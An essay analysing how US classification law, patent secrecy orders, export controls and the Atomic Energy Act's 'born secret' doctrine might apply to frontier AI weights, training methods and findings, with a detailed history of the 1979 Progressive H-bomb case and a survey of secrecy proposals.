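# Classifying Frontier AI Research as a National Security Secret

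## How governments make research secret

Frontier AI research means building, testing and understanding the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies do most of it and largely decide what to publish. The question is whether governments should take over that decision and apply to this research the secrecy rules that cover nuclear weapons and intelligence.

This section starts with American law because most of the proposals come from the United States. A government that wanted secrecy would care mainly about an AI laboratory's model weights and training methods. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model. The training methods are the algorithms, data recipes and engineering knowledge used to produce a model.

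### Ordinary classification

Classification is a legal decision that information is secret and that only authorised people may see it. Most classification in the United States is based on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supervises the system. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director, Michael Thomas, described the order as the source of the classification rules.

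The order sets three levels of classification, based on how much harm an official expects from a leak. "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage, and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and subordinates who have received this power in writing can make these decisions. A company cannot classify anything on its own initiative.

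Before classifying a document, the official must also place it in one of eight broad subject categories, which include cryptology, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". An official who wanted to classify a new training method could easily find a category for it, and would probably have little trouble describing the damage its disclosure could cause.

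The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls. If a company trains a model with its investors' money on its own computers, the weights and training methods belong to the company and meet none of these criteria. If its researchers found a technique that made models far better at attacking power grids, an official would have no authority under the order to classify it, even if the official thought disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage.

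The order does not define "control", but the rules for government contractors make it hard to argue that a grant or a licence is enough. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received, and if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls at least part of it. So most of a laboratory's independent research stays outside the system, even if the laboratory has defence contracts. As an exception, the regulation notes that the Energy Department may classify nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act even when a private person generated it.

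The order's protection for basic research is weaker than it looks. Officials may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security", but anyone who already believes that frontier AI will decide the military balance will consider the research clearly related. Other limits are similarly weak. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or to hide lawbreaking. They are also supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt, but the order gives nobody the right to enforce this last rule in court.

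Classification under the order lasts 10 years by default if the official cannot name an earlier end date, and up to 25 years for more sensitive material. Ten years is a very long time in AI. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think improper, and members of the public may ask for a declassification review. Both kinds of appeal end at an interagency panel, where the wait is probably also long by the field's standards. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

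The order sets administrative penalties: reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal, and loss of access to classified information. They apply to federal staff, contractors, licensees and grantees. Some leaks are also crimes under separate statutes.

### Secrecy by contract

A company can become subject to classification rules by agreeing to do classified work. The Department of Defense (2020) turned its industrial security manual into a federal regulation that binds contractors, licensees and grantees. The regulation covers both the classified information that agencies give them and the classified information they develop themselves.

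The agency attaches a specification to the contract listing which elements of the work are secret, and it alone decides what goes on the list. Employees who need access must hold a security clearance, a government finding that it can trust them with classified information. When the contract ends, the company returns the government's material, though it may usually keep copies for two years. A company that disagrees with a classification can challenge it in writing, and can go to the appeals panel if it has no response after 120 days, but it must protect the information in the meantime. The company must keep protecting classified information even after a leak puts it in the newspapers.

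Classification also tends to spread through an organisation's files. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractor staff who paraphrase or restate classified information must mark the new document to match the old one. If an intelligence agency gave a laboratory a classified test of a dangerous ability, an internal report describing the test would be classified too, and so would a later plan that borrowed from the report. Under the executive order, a contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

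Requiring secrecy by contract probably meets the least legal resistance of all the routes, because the company has consented. The weakness of relying on consent is that a company can refuse the contract.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, expressly covers inventions in which the government has no property interest.

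When an inventor applies for a patent, staff at the Patent Office screen the application against a list of sensitive subjects. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) points out that the current list is classified. The most recent readable version, from 1971, included solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. If an application looks sensitive, the Office shows it to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed annually without limit.

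Secrecy orders vary in severity. The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types. The mildest lets the owner use the technical data widely, as long as no disclosure is an unlawful export. A stricter type requires the owner to handle the data like any other classified material. The third is a general order for cases that fit neither description, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

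Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a tally of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before, mostly for the Navy and the Air Force. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, which is plausible but less well sourced.

Very few of these orders apply to people with no link to the government. The Patent Office calls those "John Doe" orders, and Aftergood lists 25 in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024. Nestor argues that because private inventors seldom receive the orders, hardly anyone challenges them in court, and fewer still raise constitutional objections. An inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may not know what triggered the order. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order. Inventors may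 also claim compensation, a right that a House committee in 1980 called "more illusory than real". Anyone who knowingly violates an order faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to two years in prison under the U.S. Code's *§ 186. Penalty*, and can also lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

Secrecy orders are a powerful tool for controlling AI research, but the government can't impose one until somebody files for a patent. A laboratory that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files, and patent applications don't normally contain model weights. An order can also come too late, because American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after disclosing an invention. If an AI researcher posts a paper in March and files in September, the research is already public. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, in force since 2013, widened the exceptions that allow this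 and made secrecy orders less effective. If the government began to use these orders heavily against AI companies, the companies would most likely stop applying for patents.

### Export controls

Export controls also bind private companies, whether or not they have applied for a patent. The main controls on technology with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Bureau lists more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. Items can be software or data as well as machines.

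An export can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If the government put certain training methods on the list, an American engineer might need a licence to explain them to a foreign colleague in the same office, but would not need one to discuss them with another American citizen. Export controls restrict who may receive information based on nationality and destination, whereas classification excludes everyone without authorisation, including Americans.

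The rules have a large gap because they generally do not cover software and data published without limits on further distribution. A company might need a licence to send controlled weights privately to one foreign customer, yet the regulations generally could not stop it from releasing the same weights to everybody. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

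In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. It formally did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that nobody had ever enforced the rule. The replacement deals with chips and remote access to them. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

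Some broader controls still apply, depending on what the recipient will do with an item. An exporter needs a licence for almost anything if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that the item will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau can also notify a single company by letter that a particular action needs a licence. The Institute for Law & AI calls these "is informed" letters. They would let the Bureau impose controls on one laboratory quickly, but only for uses and activities that the regulations already name.

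### Informal requests

Officials sometimes ask a company to protect information that they cannot classify. A NASA regulation, *§ 1203.405* of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies when NASA declines to fund a company's proposal but would want to classify it if it could. NASA is then supposed to tell the company why the information deserves protection, unless security considerations prevent it from explaining.

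President Trump made a related request of AI developers in June 2026, when he signed an executive order encouraging them to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A developer that grants early access can still publish afterwards. The order shows how much the government currently relies on developers' goodwill. Refusing carries no legal penalty, although a company that hopes for federal contracts or export licences may not feel entirely free to refuse.

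### The exemption for fundamental research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting research from American universities, so they tried to restrict unclassified work. Physics Today reported that they used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several scientific societies protested, and a few began to censor themselves.

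The Reagan administration set its policy on fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It drew on a National Academy of Sciences study, which had found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss. The directive therefore left the results of fundamental research open "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies had to use classification and decide before awarding a grant whether it was appropriate. They could impose no other restrictions unless a statute provided for them. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memorandum, which the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that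 Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

Physics Today pointed out a loophole at the time. The directive also told agencies to review research in progress for possible classification, so a project that began in the open might later become secret.

The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily hold back, and the policy applies only to federally funded research. It therefore covers the work of a university group that studies AI training methods on a federal grant and publishes its findings, but not a company's unpublished method for training its next model, even if the science is identical. The company's method stays out of the classification system because of the ownership condition in Executive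 Order 13526.

The table sets out what each route would mean for a laboratory.

| Route | Trigger | Whom it binds | Does it reach privately created information? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification (Executive Order 13526) | An authorised official finds that disclosure would damage national security | Federal staff, contractors, licensees and grantees | Only if the government owns, commissions or controls it | Reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access; criminal statutes cover some leaks |
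| Contract | A company agrees to do classified work | The company and its staff with access | Yes, for work under the contract; other work only if it draws on classified information and the government has a stake in it | As for ordinary classification |
| Invention secrecy order | Someone applies for a patent and a defence agency objects | The inventor and anyone else who knows of the order | Yes, once someone files | Fine of up to $10,000 or up to two years in prison; possible loss of the patent and of compensation |
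| Export controls | Someone sends a controlled item abroad or shows it to a foreign national at home | Anyone who holds the item | Yes, until someone publishes it | Civil penalties; criminal penalties for wilful violations |
| Informal request | An official asks | Nobody | Yes, if the developer agrees | None in law |

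## Information that is secret from the moment it exists

Most private AI research escapes classification because the government neither owns nor controls it. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel is secret as soon as it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never had a government job or seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The Act is the obvious model for anyone who wants to put AI companies' research under secrecy rules, because it applies without a contract, a patent application or an export.

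### What the Act covers

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the rules up to about 2002, Congress found the two too difficult to separate. One witness told senators that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet atomic espionage then strengthened the case for tight control, and the final Act covered nearly all nuclear information.

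The Act calls the protected information Restricted Data. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, and the definition from that year is still in force. It appears in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* and covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
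- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The 1946 version was almost the same, but it did not mention weapon design separately and referred to "fissionable material". Congress chose the newer term to also cover fuel for fusion reactors, such as tritium.

The definition of Restricted Data leaves out only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. It doesn't matter who produced the data, whether they are already public, or how much harm their disclosure would do. Ordinary classification requires a finding of damage, but Congress assumed the damage in advance for nuclear information. Officials can only recognise that something fits the definition, or release it, so strictly speaking nobody classifies Restricted Data.

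A private person may lawfully work out Restricted Data, but it is a crime to pass it to somebody who isn't authorised to have it. A physicist who designed a bomb alone at home could not legally show the design to a colleague and, without a security clearance, might not even be allowed to keep it.

Since 1998, Energy Department rules have allowed only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. So private information now needs an official determination, although in theory this only confirms a status it has had all along.

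### Release, penalties and injunctions

Restricted Data has no expiry date. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Energy Department must keep the data under continuous review and release whatever it can without "undue risk to the common defense and security". The stricter 1946 test allowed release only if publication would not harm security at all. Congress relaxed it because companies needed the information to build power reactors. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the system before the Energy Department existed, began giving firms permits to see Restricted Data for civilian purposes.

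The government later regretted some of what it released. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites India's 1974 nuclear test as one reason. Declassified data could not become Restricted Data again, so in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some unclassified nuclear information.

A separate category is confusingly named "Formerly Restricted Data", though the information in it is still classified, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* explains. It mostly concerns the military use of weapons, and moving it out of the Restricted Data category lets the armed forces handle it under their ordinary clearances. Since 2013, the Energy and Defense Departments have been able to move weapon designs back into Restricted Data.

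The penalties depend on the offender's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used that way faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. The penalties are the same whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully.

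The government can act before a disclosure happens. If the Department judges that somebody is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction under another section of the U.S. Code. An injunction against a writer or publisher is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication.

### Cases in which private parties gave way

In March 1950 *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the war. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine to remove parts of the article. The magazine cut several sentences, and the printing plates for those passages were destroyed, along with 3,000 copies that had already been printed.

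The Commission never had to prove to a judge that the sentences were Restricted Data. A publisher who receives such a request can't easily check whether it is justified, because the relevant guides may also be secret, and a publisher who guesses wrong risks prison. That is probably why the doctrine went nearly thirty years without a serious challenge.

In the 1960s the Commission gave four firms permits to do private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. It later asked them to stop, and they did. Officials also had to consider whether the Act covered a private company's research on controlled fusion in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Secretary of Energy first used the written-determination rule in June 2001, deciding that some privately generated information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data.

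These cases come closest to what an AI company would face. The firms were doing commercial work, partly at their own expense, and the government could halt that work or restrict who learned of it without buying anything. But they differ from the case of a company that trains language models in two ways: the centrifuge firms had entered the field under government permits, and all the enrichment work was meant to produce a material that can go into a bomb.

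### The Progressive case

Only one publisher refused to give way: *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. It commissioned the freelancer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had no access to classified documents and worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews. The editors wanted to show that the secrecy was futile and that it kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

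According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel phoned the editors to ask them not to publish, and the next day an assistant secretary offered to help them rewrite the secret passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the following day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily barred publication.

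Under the government's theory, Morland's article only had to fit the statutory definition, and the publisher had to have the state of mind that the Act requires. The government did not need to accuse Morland of stealing anything, and James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that it did not need to prove that anyone had ever classified or leaked the information.

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already available to a diligent reader. The government answered that the danger came from explaining certain ideas together for the first time. Warren accepted this because he had found concepts in the article that he could not find in public, and he gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and guessing correctly. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys", though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide,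 since a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base.

He then weighed the serious damage to the freedom of the press if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". It is hard to see how any publisher could win when the stakes are described like that.

Warren still tried to avoid a ruling. On 26 March he offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the editors refused to bargain over press freedom. Warren issued the injunction that day.

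The claim that the secret was intact soon looked weaker. In April a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote to Bethe, who had given evidence for the government, and enclosed several documents that seemed relevant to the case. Four of them were based on disclosures a Soviet physicist had made in 1976. The letter was classified as secret until 2001, and Morland (2002) then published it.

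In a recording from MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a weapons report in the public library at Los Alamos. It had been on open shelves for at least three years. By Knoll's account, the government acknowledged that the report held more secrets than Morland's article, and officials classified it again in May 1979. Warren's *Memorandum and Order* mentions the closed session on 12 June at which he heard the magazine's motion to lift the injunction. He left the injunction in place.

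The case ended because a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, setting out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb. The government had obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing secret bomb information, but the *Madison Press Connection* published Hansen's letter on 16 September. The next day the Justice Department dropped both cases as moot, according to UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). The department said it might still bring criminal charges.

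*H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* reported that some officials believed information had leaked from the government's own secret court filings. If they were right, the lawsuit had helped spread the information it was meant to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed Morland's article in November.

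The appeal ended without a decision, and no higher court has ruled on whether information assembled from public sources can be Restricted Data, or on whether the First Amendment allows such a restraint. The meaning of "reason to believe" is also unsettled. Warren inferred that the editors had such reason largely from the contents of the article, so their sincere belief that publication would benefit the country did not help them. His opinion is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and binds no other court. He also wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act, which makes it harder to tell how much his ruling depended on the born-secret doctrine.

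### AI models that output nuclear information

The Act may already apply to AI in one narrow area. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it put the explanation together entirely from public text. Morland put his article together in much the same way. A model can't be prosecuted, so the question would be whether its developer communicated the data, or perhaps the user who drew out the answer and passed it on.

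Zhang and Henderson distinguish between a model whose weights stay on the company's servers and one whose weights are published. In the first case, the company can filter the answers, and perhaps only a forbidden answer would be secret. In the second, anyone can remove the filters, so the weights, or the parts that hold the nuclear information, might have been Restricted Data since training. The company could then have committed an offence simply by releasing the model.

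Developers might also find it hard to deny that they had reason to believe harm would follow. Several publish warnings that their models could eventually help people make nuclear weapons, and Zhang and Henderson think a court could use such statements against the developers. Unfortunately, that would leave a company that studied the risk and reported it honestly in a worse legal position than one that never studied it.

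They see "a high chance" of liability for models that synthesise such information from public sources. This seems too confident, because the estimate rests heavily on Warren's ruling and no court has decided whether running a chatbot or publishing weights counts as communicating whatever a user might extract. But the Act is broad enough that a careful lawyer would not dismiss the risk.

Testers have a more immediate problem. Suppose an outside evaluator without a clearance tests a model's safeguards by asking for a weapon design, and the model gives a detailed answer. The evaluator can't tell whether it is correct, because the reference material is classified. If it is correct, the evaluator now holds Restricted Data and may be breaking the law by sending it to a colleague, or even to the developer. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a safety tester intended to injure the United States,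 but would have less trouble meeting the "reason to believe" standard. The safest course is to stop before the model produces anything useful, which defeats the purpose of the test. Serious testing of this ability therefore requires people with clearances and secure storage for the results.

The government could also start its own inquiry. Zhang and Henderson note that the Energy Department can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. They want the department to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. Private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large laboratories, they argue, but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same abilities later. They also doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool once ordinary models can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

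### An AI version of the definition

To see what a born-secret rule for AI would do, take the 1954 definition and replace its nuclear terms. Frontier models stand in for weapons, weights for special nuclear material, and answers for energy:

> *AI Restricted Data means all data concerning the design, training or use of frontier AI models, the production of their weights, or the use of those weights to produce answers or actions, unless the government has declassified it.*

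Suppose a student finds an algorithm that trains small models twice as fast. If it would also work on the largest models, it is data concerning the production of frontier weights, and was secret before the student had finished checking it. Showing it to a supervisor could be a crime. But the student can't find out whether it works at that scale, because testing it might take thousands of expensive chips. An exemption for small-scale work would solve this problem, but it would also exempt many methods for large models, because they start out as experiments on small ones.

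Frontier model weights are the easiest item to classify, because the definition covers them and there is an obvious reason to keep them secret. But unlike plutonium, a frontier model becomes ordinary when better models appear, and its weights would stay secret until someone declassified them. The rule may also fail to stop a rival who never obtains the weights and instead trains a cheaper model on answers bought through the company's public service. To prevent that, the government would have to treat the answers as secret, which the definition's wording allows, and every customer would then be handling secrets.

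The definition covers "all data concerning" the use of a frontier model, which includes a benchmark score, such as 83% on a programming test. This is plainly too broad, because buyers and regulators need scores, and a score reveals very little about how to build anything. Still, a sudden jump in a score might show a competitor that a rumoured method works. Warren mentioned a similar inference by the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. A sensible rule would have to distinguish revealing scores from harmless ones, which this definition doesn't do.

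If an ordinary user discovered that a strangely worded request gets round a model's safeguards, that discovery would also be data about the use of a frontier model. The user could not lawfully warn other users, and could report the flaw to the developer only if the staff who received the report were authorised. Anyone else could still find the same wording by typing it. Congress treated a comparable nuclear problem differently in 1980, when it created a separate category, Safeguards Information, for security measures at civilian nuclear plants. That information is controlled but unclassified, and the restriction applies only where disclosure could reasonably be expected to significantly harm public health and safety or security.

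The last item is a blog post that infers a laboratory's unpublished training method from job advertisements, published papers and the model's behaviour. It closely parallels the *Progressive* case. The definition covers the post even though the blogger had no inside source. Enforcing the rule might do more harm than the post, because by suing, the government would confirm to readers that the guess was right. In 1979 Warren wrote in his published findings that Morland's article was more accurate than anything in the public literature, which gave any foreign weapons designer who later obtained the article a reason to trust it.

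The nuclear definition is almost as sweeping on paper, but it is tied to physical things, which limits its reach. Under the U.S. Code (2023), an atomic weapon is a "device" whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, or to help develop or test one. Special nuclear material is a substance that inspectors can weigh and guard. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators that getting the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb. In the early years, the government owned essentially all of the country's fissionable material, and its facilities produced most of the relevant information. Few outsiders came close to secret information by accident, and a person who learned a secret still couldn't make a bomb without the material.

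AI has no equivalent of nuclear material. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights has the working model and needs only enough computers to run it. Those computers are physical objects that governments can count, but they are also used for weather forecasts and film effects. A frontier model's principal purpose is not weapons either, since the same weights that could help an attacker also write business letters.

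Even for nuclear research, officials found the definition too broad in one area. Under rules from 1967 and 1972, work on new ways of separating isotopes, the step that enriches uranium, may stay unclassified until it shows "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of special nuclear material. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokes that such information becomes secret at "adolescence" instead of birth. An AI rule could similarly classify a training method only once it had been shown to be capable of producing a frontier model. Officials can measure how much a uranium process yields, but testing a training method this way would require training a very large model, and by then many people at the company might have seen the method, or it might already be in a published paper.

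## Which parts of AI research might be classified, and who has proposed it

The nuclear definition, with AI terms swapped in, would cover almost everything a laboratory does. Actual proposals are narrower, though they often treat all "AI secrets" alike. A laboratory holds at least six kinds of information that a government might want to hide, and some would be much harder to hide than others.

### Six kinds of AI information

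Weights and training methods are the obvious candidates. A government might also want to hide what a model can do, such as break into a bank's network unaided. The test results behind such a claim, including the questions, the model's answers and the scores, are a separate candidate, because a company can announce a capability without releasing the evidence. Other candidates are safety flaws, meaning ways a model misbehaves or its safeguards fail, and discoveries that models make in other fields, such as mathematics, some of which could be dangerous.

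Nobody has measured most of the properties in this table, so many of the entries are rough judgements.

| Information | How easily copied | How easily found again independently | Who outside the laboratory needs it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Easily, by anyone who gets into the right computers, though the files are large | Almost never the same numbers, but a rival can train a comparable model | Customers who run the model themselves; some outside evaluators | Months as a competitive lead; much longer as a hazard |
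| Training methods | Very easily; staff carry them in their heads | Often, though proving that they work at full scale is expensive | Academic researchers; evaluators checking a developer's safety claims | Months to years, sometimes over several generations of models |
| What a model can do | In a sentence | Easily after release, with difficulty before | Buyers, regulators, people defending computer networks, voters | Until release, or until rivals catch up |
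| Test results | Easily | Easily, for anyone with the model and the questions | Outside evaluators, regulators, buyers | The life of the model; good test questions last longer |
| Safety flaws | Very easily; a flaw may be one line of text | Very easily, often by accident | Users, outside evaluators, developers of similar models | Until someone fixes them, and they may recur in later models |
| Discoveries in other fields | Easily | Increasingly easily, as rival models improve | Whoever relies on the thing discovered | Permanently for a theorem; for an attack, until defenders replace the vulnerable system |

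Training methods are probably harder to keep secret than weights. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to come up with about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The H100 is a common AI chip, and eight of them are few enough to hide almost anywhere. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and only an organisation with a great deal of computing power can find out which. A laboratory's most valuable secret may therefore be the short list of methods that worked in large experiments, which an employee could memorise and take to a competitor.

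Nobody can carry a model's weights out in their memory, but how long the weights should stay secret depends on the concern. Their competitive value fades as better models appear, so a fixed expiry date would suit that concern. It would be wrong for a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, because a stolen copy could still do so ten years later.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods. Two independent discoveries within months suggest that hiding such a discovery does not stop others from making it. They are weak evidence about foreign laboratories, though, because the two companies are neighbours with similar models. This is also the area where the US government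 has come closest to imposing secrecy. The NSA, the agency that breaks foreign codes, is considering security clearances for the researchers and a first look at their findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

### Secrecy to win a race

The best-known case for keeping AI research secret is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human knowledge work, by about 2027. He expected such systems to then automate AI research and make a decade of progress in a year, leading to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He thought superintelligence would decide any military competition between the United States and China.

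In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of ordinary start-ups when they should have been preparing to defend against China's Ministry of State Security. He wanted to protect both weights and training methods, but the methods first. He argued that the theft of the weights of GPT-4, then the leading model, would hardly matter, because only the weights of a future AGI would be decisive. The methods needed protection immediately because the laboratories were already inventing the ones that AGI would use. He thought these methods could be worth as much as ten to a hundred times more computing power.

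Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to hold security clearances and work in secure rooms, and data centres to be cut off from outside networks. He didn't think private companies could manage this alone and predicted that the government would take over in some form. In a podcast that *Control Plane* quotes, he described a joint venture between the laboratories, cloud providers and the government, and said that intelligence agencies would at least have to run the laboratories' security.

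Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's short timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The timeline matters less for weights, which companies should guard anyway, but it matters a lot for methods, because the harm from closing off a research field grows with every year of secrecy. A policy that seems tolerable for three years before a decisive breakthrough looks much worse if the breakthrough takes twenty. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reported that the essay nevertheless won its author an audience in Washington and became the investment thesis of his $1.5 billion hedge fund.

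In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the goods they needed. It did not ask Congress to classify anything, but a large enough programme of contracts could bring much of the industry under classification rules without any new secrecy law.

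AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that the debate has mostly been about whether to have a Manhattan Project for AI, with little attention to the security, buildings and staff it would need. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another plan written with the race against China in mind, warns that American data centres depend on components made in China, many of which could be compromised for surveillance. Restricting access to documents would do little to protect research methods if spies could get them from the hardware.

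In December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke on a Free Press podcast about meetings with Biden administration officials that spring. He said he told them that nobody could restrict access to mathematics that was already public. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if it had to. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings were a large part of why he endorsed Donald Trump.

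Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz was apparently there too. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), an interviewer brought the meeting up again and described both men as dismayed by what they had heard. But both invest in AI companies and opposed the administration's AI policy, and there appears to be no published record of the meeting to check their account against. There is also no clear public denial of this particular remark, though silence from unnamed officials proves very little. Somebody probably did say something like this, but as a comment on what governments are capable of rather than as a plan.

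Such a plan would have been odd. The mathematics underneath AI is mostly calculus, probability and linear algebra, which millions of students learn, so a government could only hope to hide new training methods. The precedent from physics is also exaggerated. The United States did keep research on controlled fusion secret until 1958, but most of physics stayed open throughout the Cold War. Ordinary classification also doesn't cover a private company's own research, so officials would have needed a new law or the companies' consent.

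### Secrecy to slow research everywhere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wants to restrict research for nearly the opposite reason. Its researchers think that whoever builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques will probably lose control of it, and that human extinction is a likely result. They think an American victory in the race would be as bad as a Chinese one.

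*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that governments and developers may need to limit the publication of powerful training methods. It lists classification, secrecy orders on inventions and the born-secret doctrine as precedents to study. It also suggests that people have probably neglected the security of methods more than the security of model weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a later project supervised by MIRI staff, examines the legal obstacles to classifying AI research in the United States.

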